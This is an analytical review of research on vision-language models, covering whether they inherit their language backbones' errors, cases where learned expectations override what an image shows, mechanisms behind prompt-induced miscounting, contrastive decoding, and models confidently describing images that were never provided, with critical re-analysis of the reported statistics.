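A multimodal model inherits any confident errors its language model makes only if enough of that language model survives multimodal training. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the original language model in individual attention heads.

They gave a model some context, a question and either a correct or a false answer. In one example, a passage about an English hill mentions the Lake District National Park, but the false answer places the view in the Yorkshire Dales. They then trained a linear probe on each attention head's output at the last word of the answer to tell correct answers from false ones. A head's Truth Score is its probe's accuracy on new examples. For multimodal models, the context could be an image.

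Next they compared the scores of heads at the same position in two models. Vicuna-7B is the backbone of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, and Qwen2.5 is the backbone of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5 Omni. When they probed a multimodal model and its backbone with the same dataset, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. With different datasets, such as text for Vicuna and images for LLaVA, the correlation was 0.51 to 0.64. The correlation between Vicuna and an unrelated model, Mistral-7B, was only 0.04 to 0.08.

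The correlations across datasets are more informative, because some of the higher correlations come from giving both models the same text, which two networks with almost the same weights will process in almost the same way. The weights had hardly changed. The average difference in attention-head weights, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared differences), was about 0.03 between Vicuna and the LLaVA models derived from it, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

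The comparison with Mistral is weaker evidence than it looks. Heads have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect the fifth head of a layer in Mistral to do the same job as the fifth head in Vicuna. Mistral may have equally useful heads in other places. The low correlation does show that models of this size don't all match.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the useful heads survive training because it mostly changes the early layers, while 16 of LLaVA-1.5's 20 highest-scoring heads are in layers 10 to 31. But those are 22 of the model's 32 layers, so about 14 of 20 heads picked at random would be there too, on average.

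### Using the backbone's scores to correct its descendants

If the same heads do the same job in both models, scores from the backbone should be useful in the multimodal model. Choi and colleagues tested this with a method called TruthProbe, which makes high-scoring heads count for more. At each layer $l$, the output $o_l^h$ of head $h$ is multiplied by a gate $g_l^h$ before it is added to the rest:

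$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{Concat}_h\left(g_l^h \cdot o_l^h\right), \qquad g_l^h = 1 + \lambda \cdot \text{norm}(S_l^h)$$

Here $x_l$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, $S_l^h$ is the Truth Score, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. No head is switched off. The table shows results with Truth Scores taken from the text-only backbone. POPE accuracy is for COCO photographs, and lower CHAIR scores are better.

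| Model | POPE accuracy (%) | Captions with an invented object (%) | Invented share of objects named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.9 → 86.7 | 23.0 → 17.4 | 6.99 → 5.36 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.7 → 88.3 | 13.4 → 11.2 | 6.91 → 4.94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | 87.6 → 88.1 | 13.2 → 12.2 | 6.14 → 5.56 |
| Qwen2.5 Omni | 85.1 → 87.3 | 11.4 → 10.8 | 5.26 → 5.94 |

Captions improved most. In LLaVA-1.5, the number of captions with an invented object fell from 115 to 87 out of 500. Scores from the backbone usually worked about as well as or better than scores from the multimodal model itself. The main exception was Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, whose own scores reduced the share of captions with an invented object to 7.8%. Random gates made POPE results worse, so the gains did not come from disturbing the heads arbitrarily.

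The POPE results are weaker evidence. Half of POPE's questions ask about absent objects, so a model's accuracy and the share of present objects it identified together give the rate at which it correctly denied absent ones. That rate fell from 94.7% to 93.3% for LLaVA-1.5, and it also fell slightly for LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct. These three models identified more of the present objects but also said "yes" more often to absent ones.

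Truth Scores measure how well a head's output separates answers that agree with the context from answers that contradict it. The multimodal model therefore inherits mechanisms for using context, but the experiment does not show that it repeats the backbone's factual errors. Vicuna could give the wrong birthday and LLaVA the right one, or the reverse, and the correlations would be the same.

### The same model before and after

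A more direct test is to give the backbone and the multimodal model the same text questions. In *Sight Beyond Text*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained several language models on LLaVA's image data, then tested each language model without the encoder.

Image training with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, raised LLaMA2-7B's score from 38.9% to 46.0%. But image training that updated all the weights lowered Vicuna-7B's score from 47.0% to 35.8%. Vicuna-7B is a version of the older LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. LLaMA-7B also scored 35.8% after the same image training, so the image training may have erased what instruction training had added.

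Most of the change in truthfulness probably came from the training text rather than the images. When Tu and colleagues trained LLaMA2 models on the accompanying text alone, the results were similar. Including the pictures added 2.5 percentage points on average. So a model's truthfulness can change during multimodal training because its developers trained it on more text, written in a different style.

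Two studies measured calibration as well as accuracy, and their results conflict. Both used expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a score of zero is perfect. Chen and colleagues tested four pairs of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested two pairs on MMLU together with ARC, a set of school science questions.

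| Study | Backbone → multimodal model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-7B | 37.5 → 42.1 | 0.213 → 0.224 |
| Chen and colleagues | Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-13B | 41.4 → 43.1 | 0.253 → 0.308 |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA2-13B-Chat → LLaVA-LLaMA2 | 40.0 → 40.7 | 0.267 → 0.229 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen-7B → Qwen-VL-Chat | 42.4 → 50.0 | 0.134 → 0.099 |
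| Kim and colleagues | Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-7B | 53.9 → 39.8 | 0.201 → 0.420 |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 83.4 → 81.0 | 0.034 → 0.078 |

Both groups tested version 1.5 of Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-7B. One found a small gain in accuracy and almost no change in calibration, and the other found a large loss in both. They used different selections of questions, and small models are sensitive to how a multiple-choice question is laid out. Kim and colleagues found a change in the same direction with two other measures of confidence, so their result doesn't depend on which measure they used. Their Qwen comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multimodal training, because the multimodal model had also been through instruction training and the backbone had not.

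The studies do agree that the language models were overconfident before images were added. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the average confidence of the four backbone language models was 13 to 27 percentage points above their accuracy. For the multimodal models, the gap was 10 to 31 points. This is the most direct evidence that multimodal models inherit confident errors in general from their backbones, though the models tested are from 2023 and much weaker than current ones.

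A drop in accuracy need not mean the model has lost the facts. Kim and colleagues trained a small module that supplies LLaVA with made-up visual features when there is no image, and left the rest of the model unchanged. LLaVA's accuracy on the same kind of questions rose from 39.8% to 62.2%, higher than Vicuna's. They had trained the module on 2,000 questions of that kind, so part of the gain may come from learning the format. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy rose from 34% to 66%, the same score that reversing every answer would give.

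### What changes and what stays

Other comparisons suggest that the damage depends on the task. According to *Locate-then-Merge* (2025), Llama3 and Mistral became less accurate on most text datasets after visual instruction tuning, with the largest losses in school mathematics (GSM8K) and the harder ARC questions. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that the choice of backbone mattered more than that of image data, and that common-sense reasoning sometimes improved. In 60% of the improved cases, a picture could have conveyed the relevant knowledge.

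Most of the language model's weights stay in place, but the small part that changes is necessary for using images. *Locate-then-Merge* found that putting the original language model's weights back into the multimodal model sharply reduced its accuracy on images.

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, asked whether visual training changes how a model handles text. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order, and asked models to count how many there were of each. This is easy from the finished picture but hard from the code, because the model has to work out which lines belong together and at what angles they meet.

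Singh and colleagues compared two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, with the language models they were built on, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo. The multimodal models did well when given the picture, but with only the code they did about as badly as the language models, even with worked examples and room to reason. Linear probes used to predict the number of shapes from the models' internal features did no better on the multimodal versions. LLaVA was also tested, but its results are not very informative because it got only 6% right even with the picture.

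Given text input, these multimodal models behaved much like the language models they came from. This supports the premise that the language model survives multimodal training, and makes it less likely that training on images corrects what a model learned from text. But counting shapes tests spatial reasoning, not memory for facts, so it cannot show whether particular factual errors survive.

To test that, researchers would have to check whether a backbone and its multimodal descendant give the same wrong answers to the same questions. The studies above compare overall scores, and two models can both get 40% right while making different mistakes. Errors on questions about images are also harder to trace to the backbone. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language models on questions that require outside knowledge. Some errors occurred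 because the model did not recognise the subject, but others remained after it had. These may be gaps in the backbone's knowledge, or facts that it can recall from text but not from an image. Vo and colleagues found that the models' internal features gave only a weak signal of whether a fact was accessible.

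## When does expectation override the image?

A language model can learn from text alone that an Adidas logo has three stripes and that chickens have two legs, and a multimodal model built on it is usually right to expect the same in a picture. When the picture shows something else, this expectation, called a language prior, can mislead the model. How often it does depends on how strong the prior is and how much information the model gets from the image.

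### The prior and the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how the two combine. Suppose the question is how many stripes a logo has, and only three and four are plausible. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{three}\mid I,q)}{P(\text{four}\mid I,q)} = \log\frac{P(\text{three}\mid q)}{P(\text{four}\mid q)} + \log\frac{P(I\mid \text{three},q)}{P(I\mid \text{four},q)}$$

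Here $I$ is the image and $q$ is the question. The first term on the right is the language prior and the second is the visual evidence. Without the logarithms, the odds of an answer given the image are the prior odds times the weight of the evidence.

Suppose someone has added a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo, and the model's prior odds are 99 to 1 for three stripes. If the evidence from the image favours four by 20 to 1, the combined odds are 99 to 20 for three, and the model answers "three" with a probability of 0.83. If the evidence favours four by 500 to 1, the probability falls to about 0.17. The prior therefore makes the wrong answer more likely only when the evidence for four is weak, in this case weaker than 99 to 1.

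The prior is useful on ordinary pictures. If a blurred photograph of a genuine three-stripe logo makes four stripes look 20 times as likely as three, the model will still probably give the correct answer, "three".

"Evidence" here means what the model extracts from the image, which may be much less than a person can see. So when a model gives a wrong answer that matches its expectations, its prior may be very strong or its evidence very weak, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

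### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested how such expectations affect answers, using 1,392 images of seven kinds. They added a leg to 91 animals, altered car and shoe logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, and included optical illusions and grids they designed. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", because many earlier tests had included the false claim in the question. The five models, all from the first half of 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

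On unaltered images, all five models identified every subject and answered every counting question correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers described the subject's usual form instead of what the image showed. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%.

The overall average slightly overstates the models' accuracy. The questions about illusions had yes/no answers, and half of those pictures were unaltered, so a model could get about half of them right by repeating the textbook answer. The average for the other six kinds of image was 11.4%.

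These errors also came with high confidence. When Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 to rate their confidence, the ratings averaged 91%, but the two models were right only 18% of the time.

The perfect score on unaltered images shows that the models knew the usual numbers, but it does not show that they could count. A model that knows chickens have two legs can answer correctly just by recognising the chicken. Further experiments help separate the effect of a strong prior from that of weak evidence.

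In one experiment, the researchers removed the background, which makes the subject harder to recognise. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points to 38.14%, while the share of expected answers fell by 41 points to 35.12%. Many expected answers were therefore replaced by other wrong answers, revealing poor counting that the prior had hidden.

A hint had a similar effect on o4-mini. The researchers showed it labelled pictures of a normal animal and a five-legged one, then warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its share of expected answers dropped from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. GPT-4.1 improved much more, from 9.5% to 60.8%. However, 68 of the 91 animals had five legs, so a model could have scored about 75% by copying the "five" from the example.

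Writing the subject's name above the picture had the opposite effect, lowering average accuracy from 17.05% to 12.56%. Vo and colleagues take this to confirm that the bias comes from text. The result shows that a word can strengthen an expectation, but the word "Adidas" would also strengthen an expectation that a model had learned from photographs of the logo.

In o3, o4-mini and Grok 4, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer and then declined, while the models gave the expected answer less and less often. The decline doesn't prove that too much reasoning does harm, because the researchers did not control its length and the models may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures. o3 did not reason at all on 36.1% of the questions. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by less than two points.

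Vo and colleagues tested whether the evidence reached the backbone by training linear probes on a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. The probes were right 95.26% of the time on the vision encoder's output, 91.24% after the adapter and 89.08% at the backbone's last layer. The model itself scored 49.71%, about chance, because it almost always answered "four".

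The researchers conclude that the backbone overrides evidence the encoder has captured. That is plausible, but the same model scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, so it counted poorly even when it had no reason to expect either number. The probes learned from about 5,600 labelled examples and may have used information that the model never learned to use for counting.

### Do models from 2026 still do this?

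Expectation can override the image in GPT-5, though less often on some kinds of image. On counting questions about images from Vo and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 30.72% overall, with 84.72% on chess pieces but 4.76% on animals' legs. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on other counting questions and reports that it was right about 93.2% of the original images but only 15.1% of the altered ones. It gave the expected answer for 84.5% of the altered images. On industrial images, however, GPT-5 scored higher on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

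*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models. The researchers made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Most of the counts were small. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on four-option multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones, and 77% of the errors on altered images gave the usual count. People who saw each image for a few seconds scored 98.9% on ordinary images and 97.5% on altered ones.

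Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. The open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%) did better on the altered images. All of these models were tested with reasoning switched off, and neither of the two closed models was its developer's strongest by the end of 2026. Switching reasoning on in four open models raised their average accuracy on altered images by 3.8 points, so reasoning alone would probably not close the gap.

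The pattern of errors fits the formula. Counting gets harder as the number of things increases, so the evidence from the image should weaken. Accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Missing parts, which leave only a gap in the image, also misled the models more than extra parts, which are visible. The models gave the usual count for 64–67% of images with something removed but only 22–36% of those with something added.

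Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* that many models had more visual evidence available than their answers suggested. They put up to 32 worked examples into the prompt, including altered images with correct answers, and asked about number, colour, shape, direction and position. With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones.

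The examples add no information about the picture in question, so the models must already have extracted enough to answer the questions they now got right. The researchers kept the possible answers balanced across the examples, which rules out the simple copying that may have helped GPT-4.1. The examples probably weakened the prior by showing that unusual pictures were common in this test. If so, they should also reduce accuracy where the prior had been compensating for weak evidence. This happened in counting, the hardest task. The 235B model gained 29.4 points on altered images but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. The 4B and 8B models gained less overall, and their gains were not concentrated on altered images, so we can't assume they had the same unused evidence.

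### Expectations can come from pictures too

These errors may not all be inherited from the language model, because a multimodal model is also trained on many photographs of two-legged chickens and could have learned the usual number of legs from them. Vo and colleagues accept that the knowledge comes from both text and images.

Wang and colleagues also count expectations about pose and layout as priors, such as an object facing sideways rather than up or down. These patterns appear constantly in photographs, but writers seldom mention them, so they would be hard to learn from text. On pictures that violated expectations about direction, worked examples raised Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy by 39.8 points, more than in any other task.

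Alzahrani and colleagues tested the role of words by removing the subject's name from the question, for instance by writing "animal" instead of "parrot". Accuracy and the share of expected answers hardly changed. They conclude that the knowledge must come from the visual side. Their experiment shows that an image of a parrot is enough to trigger the expectation, but it doesn't show where the model learned it. The language backbone could have learned from text that parrots have two legs, then applied this fact once the visual features indicated a parrot.

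A model can't predict two legs until it has identified the animal as a bird, which in these experiments it does from the image. The prior in the formula should therefore be what the model predicts after it has identified the subject but before it has processed the altered detail. A blank image removes the information that identifies the subject as well as the altered detail, so using one may underestimate the prior.

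An expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks grew steadily from the edge to the centre, then changed one cell. Nobody had published these patterns, so no model could have memorised them. Average accuracy was still only 22.44%, and 56.02% of the wrong answers gave the number that would have continued the pattern. The models may have inherited part of this habit from their language model, which also learns to continue patterns, but the specific wrong number came from the grid.

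To isolate what the text contributes, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked models to fill in a missing word with and without the image. One caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The text alone suggests volleyball, but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. They define the strength of the prior as

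$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w}\mid \text{text})}{P(\hat{w}\mid \text{text}) + P(w^{*}\mid \text{text})}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the model's guess from text alone and $w^{*}$ the correct word. If the guess is correct, the score is 0.5. If it is wrong, a score near 1 means that the model strongly preferred it to the correct word.

Across 2,839 captions, higher scores were associated with more errors in all five models tested. This supports the theory, but part of the result is expected, because captions are easier to complete when the missing word can be guessed from the text.

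A stricter test used only cases where the model had correctly answered separate questions about the picture, such as whether the women were playing soccer and whether they were playing volleyball. Accuracy was still 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when the prior score was 0.99 or more. But it was about 90% or higher in every model, so a strong prior seldom overrode the relevant evidence when the models clearly had it. Some of the groups contained fewer than 60 cases, so the small differences are uncertain.

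When the prior did win, the model had often perceived the image poorly as well. Gemma 3 4B correctly rejected the misleading alternative only 16.1% of the time when it kept its wrong guess from the text, compared with 59.8% when the image corrected that guess. Fang and colleagues also note that stronger models make this kind of error less often in simple conflicts between text and image.

### Attention heads that copy a false number

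A user can create a misleading expectation in the prompt. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with three models of about 7 billion parameters. The researchers selected images whose objects a model had counted correctly, then asked it to describe more objects than the image contained. For instance, they asked for a description of "the four waterlilies in the image" when there were three.

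The models copied the false number in roughly 20–40% of cases when there were two to four objects, mostly when the number was only one too high. With more than four objects, the rate rose to as much as 80–90%. The models were also less confident about larger numbers when asked neutrally for a count. This again fits the formula, because the same false prompt had more influence when the evidence was weaker. However, the correlation between the original probabilities and the copying across individual images was only moderate in two models (0.37 and 0.46) and weak in the third (0.10).

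The researchers then looked for attention heads responsible for the copying. They replaced each head's output with its average, which removes information specific to the prompt, and checked whether the model went back to giving the true count. Finally, they switched off the most influential heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models.

| Model | Repeated the false count (%) | Gave the true count (%) |
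|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 → 1.4 | 45.7 → 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 → 3.2 | 37.7 → 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 → 10.2 | 30.5 → 70.9 |

Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers had much less effect. Switching off the targeted heads barely harmed ordinary counting, and it also stopped most copying of false colours.

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but share the language model Qwen2, and five of the ten most influential heads were the same in both. This is good evidence that the copying mechanism comes from the language model. The error, however, arises only because there is an image. In a text-only model, copying would usually be appropriate, since no picture would contradict a request to describe four waterlilies.

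Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, looked for conflict within individual heads. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so they could split it exactly into a part from the visual tokens and a part from the text tokens:

$$O = O^{\text{image}} + O^{\text{text}}$$

They estimated how much each part raised or lowered the score of the answer the model was about to give. In some heads, the text part supported the answer while the image part opposed it. Weakening only the text part of those heads reduced hallucination across five benchmarks. Text positions in later layers already hold information that earlier heads moved there from the image, so the split doesn't perfectly separate language from vision. The text part also includes words the model has just written, which matter more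 as an answer gets longer.

### Do feed-forward layers push against the image?

Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Earlier research suggests that these networks store much of a model's factual knowledge, so they are a natural place to look for the prior.

In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. They then compared the results before and after each component to measure how far it moved the model towards or away from the correct answer. They used 50 of the adversarial POPE questions, 40 that the model answered correctly and 10 that it answered incorrectly.

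Attention moved the model towards the correct answer by an average of 1.2 when its final answer was right and 0.8 when it was wrong. The feed-forward networks in layers 16 to 22 moved the model towards the correct answer by 8.4 when its final answer was right, but away from the correct answer by 3.5 when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues conclude that these networks are the source of language priors that override the image.

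Ten errors are too few to support such a general claim. The contributions of all the components add up to the change in the model's preference between its first layer and its answer, so when the answer is wrong, at least one component has usually pushed toward it. Finding that the feed-forward networks did so and attention did not is informative. But the researchers did not measure what the model expected without the image, so they can't tell whether the networks relied on a stored expectation or misinterpreted unclear visual features.

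Weakening the suspected networks had little effect. When Guo and colleagues cut the feed-forward output of layer 18 by 60%, accuracy on the adversarial POPE questions about COCO photographs went from 85.1% to 85.2%. On questions about A-OKVQA photographs, it fell from 80.4% to 79.5%. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%, but the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there. If this layer were a major source of hallucination, we would expect a larger improvement.

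### Subtracting the prior

If the prior causes the errors, subtracting it should correct them. This is the idea of contrastive decoding. The model processes the question twice, once with the real image and once with a blank or distorted one. The second run estimates what the model would answer with little or no visual evidence. The method then subtracts some of that preference from the first:

$$s' = s_{\text{image}} - \alpha\, s_{\text{blank}}$$

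Each $s$ is the log-odds of one answer against the other, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the prior to subtract. In the example of the four-striped logo, where the image favors "four" by 20 to 1, the log-odds of "three" against "four" are 4.60 without the image and 1.60 with it. Subtracting half the prior gives $1.60 - 2.30 = -0.70$, so the model answers "four".

This also makes contrastive decoding a test of the theory. Subtracting the prior can correct an error when the evidence favoured the right answer too weakly, but not when the evidence itself favoured the wrong answer and the prior did not. It can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, for example when the picture is blurred but the logo really does have three stripes, as the prior predicts.

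The best-known version, Visual Contrastive Decoding, was published in 2024 and uses a distorted copy of the image. Guo and colleagues compared it with ordinary decoding in all three POPE settings, using three models and three sets of photographs. It lowered accuracy in 23 of the 27 comparisons and raised it in three. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial questions about COCO photographs fell from 85.1% to 81.2%. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object rose from 49.8% to 58.6%, but the share fell for InstructBLIP.

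These results come from researchers promoting a rival method, and a different setting of $\alpha$ might have done better. A distorted image also measures the prior imperfectly, since it may still show enough to identify the subject. But if priors caused most invented objects and contrastive decoding removed them cleanly, it should not have made the results worse so often.

### When the image misleads

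*When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) argues that language priors don't explain most errors about attributes. The researchers asked three small models yes/no questions about colour, material and state, such as whether a jacket was leather, and examined 10,791 cases where the correct answer was "no". They ran every question with the real image and with a plain grey one, and recorded the log-odds of "yes" against "no" each time.

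The log-odds with the real image, called the visual signal, correlated strongly with errors, at 0.755 to 0.835. The log-odds with the grey image, used to measure the prior, correlated only weakly, at 0.066 to 0.177. A classifier that used only the prior was right 58.5% to 59.0% of the time, barely above the 57.9% from always choosing the more common outcome.

The first comparison is much less informative than it seems. What Zhang and colleagues call the visual signal is the whole left-hand side of the log-odds formula, so it includes the prior. It also determines the answer. The model answers "yes", and so makes an error, exactly when this number is at or above zero. A strong correlation between the two follows from the definitions. In fact, if $p$ is the share of wrong answers, the rank correlation between a quantity and whether it exceeds a threshold is

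$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

regardless of what the quantity measures, as long as its values are all different. The error rates below combine colour, material and state.

| Model | Wrong answers (%) | Correlation implied by the error rate | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.5 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 26.0 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.7 | 0.835 | 0.835 |

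The reported correlations therefore contain no information beyond the error rates.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues has the same problem. They found 278 cases where the model favoured "yes" with the grey image but "no" with the real one, and report that it hallucinated in none of them. It could not have, because they selected cases where the model answered "no" and "no" was correct. These cases show that a real image can overcome a prior. Measuring how often it fails to would also require counting the cases where the prior favoured "yes" and the model answered "yes" with the real image.

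The classifier's accuracy is also hard to interpret. The 57.9% baseline exactly matches the share of all questions whose correct answer is "no" (3,597 of 6,212). If the classifier had been predicting errors among only those questions, the baseline for Qwen2.5-VL-3B would have been about 74%. So the figures probably measure how well the prior predicts the correct answer, not how well it predicts the model's mistakes.

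Some of the evidence against the prior holds up. The prior correlated only weakly with errors, though a grey image does not capture expectations that depend on recognising the subject. Contrastive decoding did not reduce colour errors in any of the three models. One of the study's tables shows unchanged error rates and another shows higher ones, for example 38.0% instead of 33.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

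Yet the researchers' own remedy for colour errors also subtracts the grey-image prior, with a strength set in advance. It cut the rate of false "yes" answers by 11 to 17 points, but much of that drop came from making the models answer "no" more often. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of "yes" answers fell from 55.6% to 43.7%, while overall accuracy rose only from 73.9% to 75.1%. The prior does seem to matter somewhat for colours. Colour words with a stronger average prior towards "yes" tended to have higher error rates (a correlation of 0.42 across 49 words). For materials the correlation was 0.03.

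Materials provide the best evidence against the prior as a general explanation for wrong "yes" answers. For words such as "rubber", "paper" and "leather", the average prior was neutral or favoured "no", yet Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly answered "yes" in 44.4%, 41.9% and 26.0% of cases. When the model leans towards "no" without the image but wrongly answers "yes" with it, the image must have changed the answer, and subtracting the prior would only make "yes" more likely.

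The vision encoder may not be at fault, even though these errors look modality-specific. A classifier trained on features from layer 28 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 36 layers cut false "yes" answers about materials by 10.8 points, but it also missed 5.6 points more of the materials that were present. Some of the correct information had therefore reached the backbone without affecting the answer. Zhang and colleagues could not determine whether the training data contained too few examples of these materials or the models had failed to match the visual information to the right words.

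## Why do models describe images they were never given?

Without an image, a multimodal model has only the text and what it learned in training. If a user asks "What is the license plate number shown?" and no picture has arrived, the model should point that out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro this question without an image, and it answered that the plate was from Texas and read BYR 3342.

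### Two hundred questions without pictures

The question comes from Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that were never provided, with ten questions in each of 20 categories. Asadi and colleagues call an answer a mirage if it describes a missing image without any sign of doubt. They distinguish mirages from hallucinations because in a mirage the model invents the whole input instead of a detail in it. A mirage is still a hallucination in the broad sense, since nothing in the input supports it.

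The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described visual details of missing images more than 60% of the time. The details varied between models. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a newspaper as Spanish, but as Chinese when its reasoning was set to low.

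These rates depend on the prompt. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Models detected the missing image more often in the companies' chat products than through the programming interface that developers use, but this difference disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1".

In the medical experiment, the researchers used a similar line, falsely telling Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, and asked for a description and a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, a heart trace (ECG), a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came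 up often. If a user's photograph of a mole failed to upload, the model could therefore report a cancer it had made up.

The bias towards disease may arise because people tend to publish and discuss medical scans that show something wrong. The bias may not appear in every model. When asked in Phantom-0 to interpret a chest X-ray that was not provided, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality.

### How much of a benchmark can a model guess?

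Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the visual input. Without it, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. Models can answer many of the questions from the wording, general knowledge or leaked test data. As the researchers note, the result does not show that models ignore the images they do receive.

The percentage of accuracy a model keeps without images also includes lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, was scored on yes/no questions, so a model that gets 75% right with images would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical exam with five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 43.9% right without images and 65.5% with them. It kept 67% of its accuracy, but only 52% of its margin over random guessing.

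To find questions that need the image, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without it, which was about three quarters of them. That figure overstates how many questions can be answered without the image, because if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions. The table gives accuracy before and after the removal. The first column of scores comes from the published counts of correct answers.

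| Benchmark | Model | No image (%) | With image (%) | With image, remaining questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
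| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |

The last column is good evidence that models use images, at least on MMMU-Pro. All three models had failed the remaining questions without the image, but they got 67–73% right with it. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, they did little better than chance even with the image, so a high score on the full benchmark is weak evidence that a model can interpret a microscope image.

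In these counts, the images added slightly more to Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the two biomedical benchmarks than the model achieved without them. This conflicts with the statement by Asadi and colleagues that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images in every case. Swapping Gemini 3 Pro's counts with GPT-5.1's would remove the conflict, so the two labels may have been switched.

### The guesser that beat radiologists

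The most extreme result involves a model that cannot take images. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from 100,000 questions and answers in ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, on the remaining text. On test questions that were not in its training data, the model scored higher than every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat the radiologists' average score by more than 10%.

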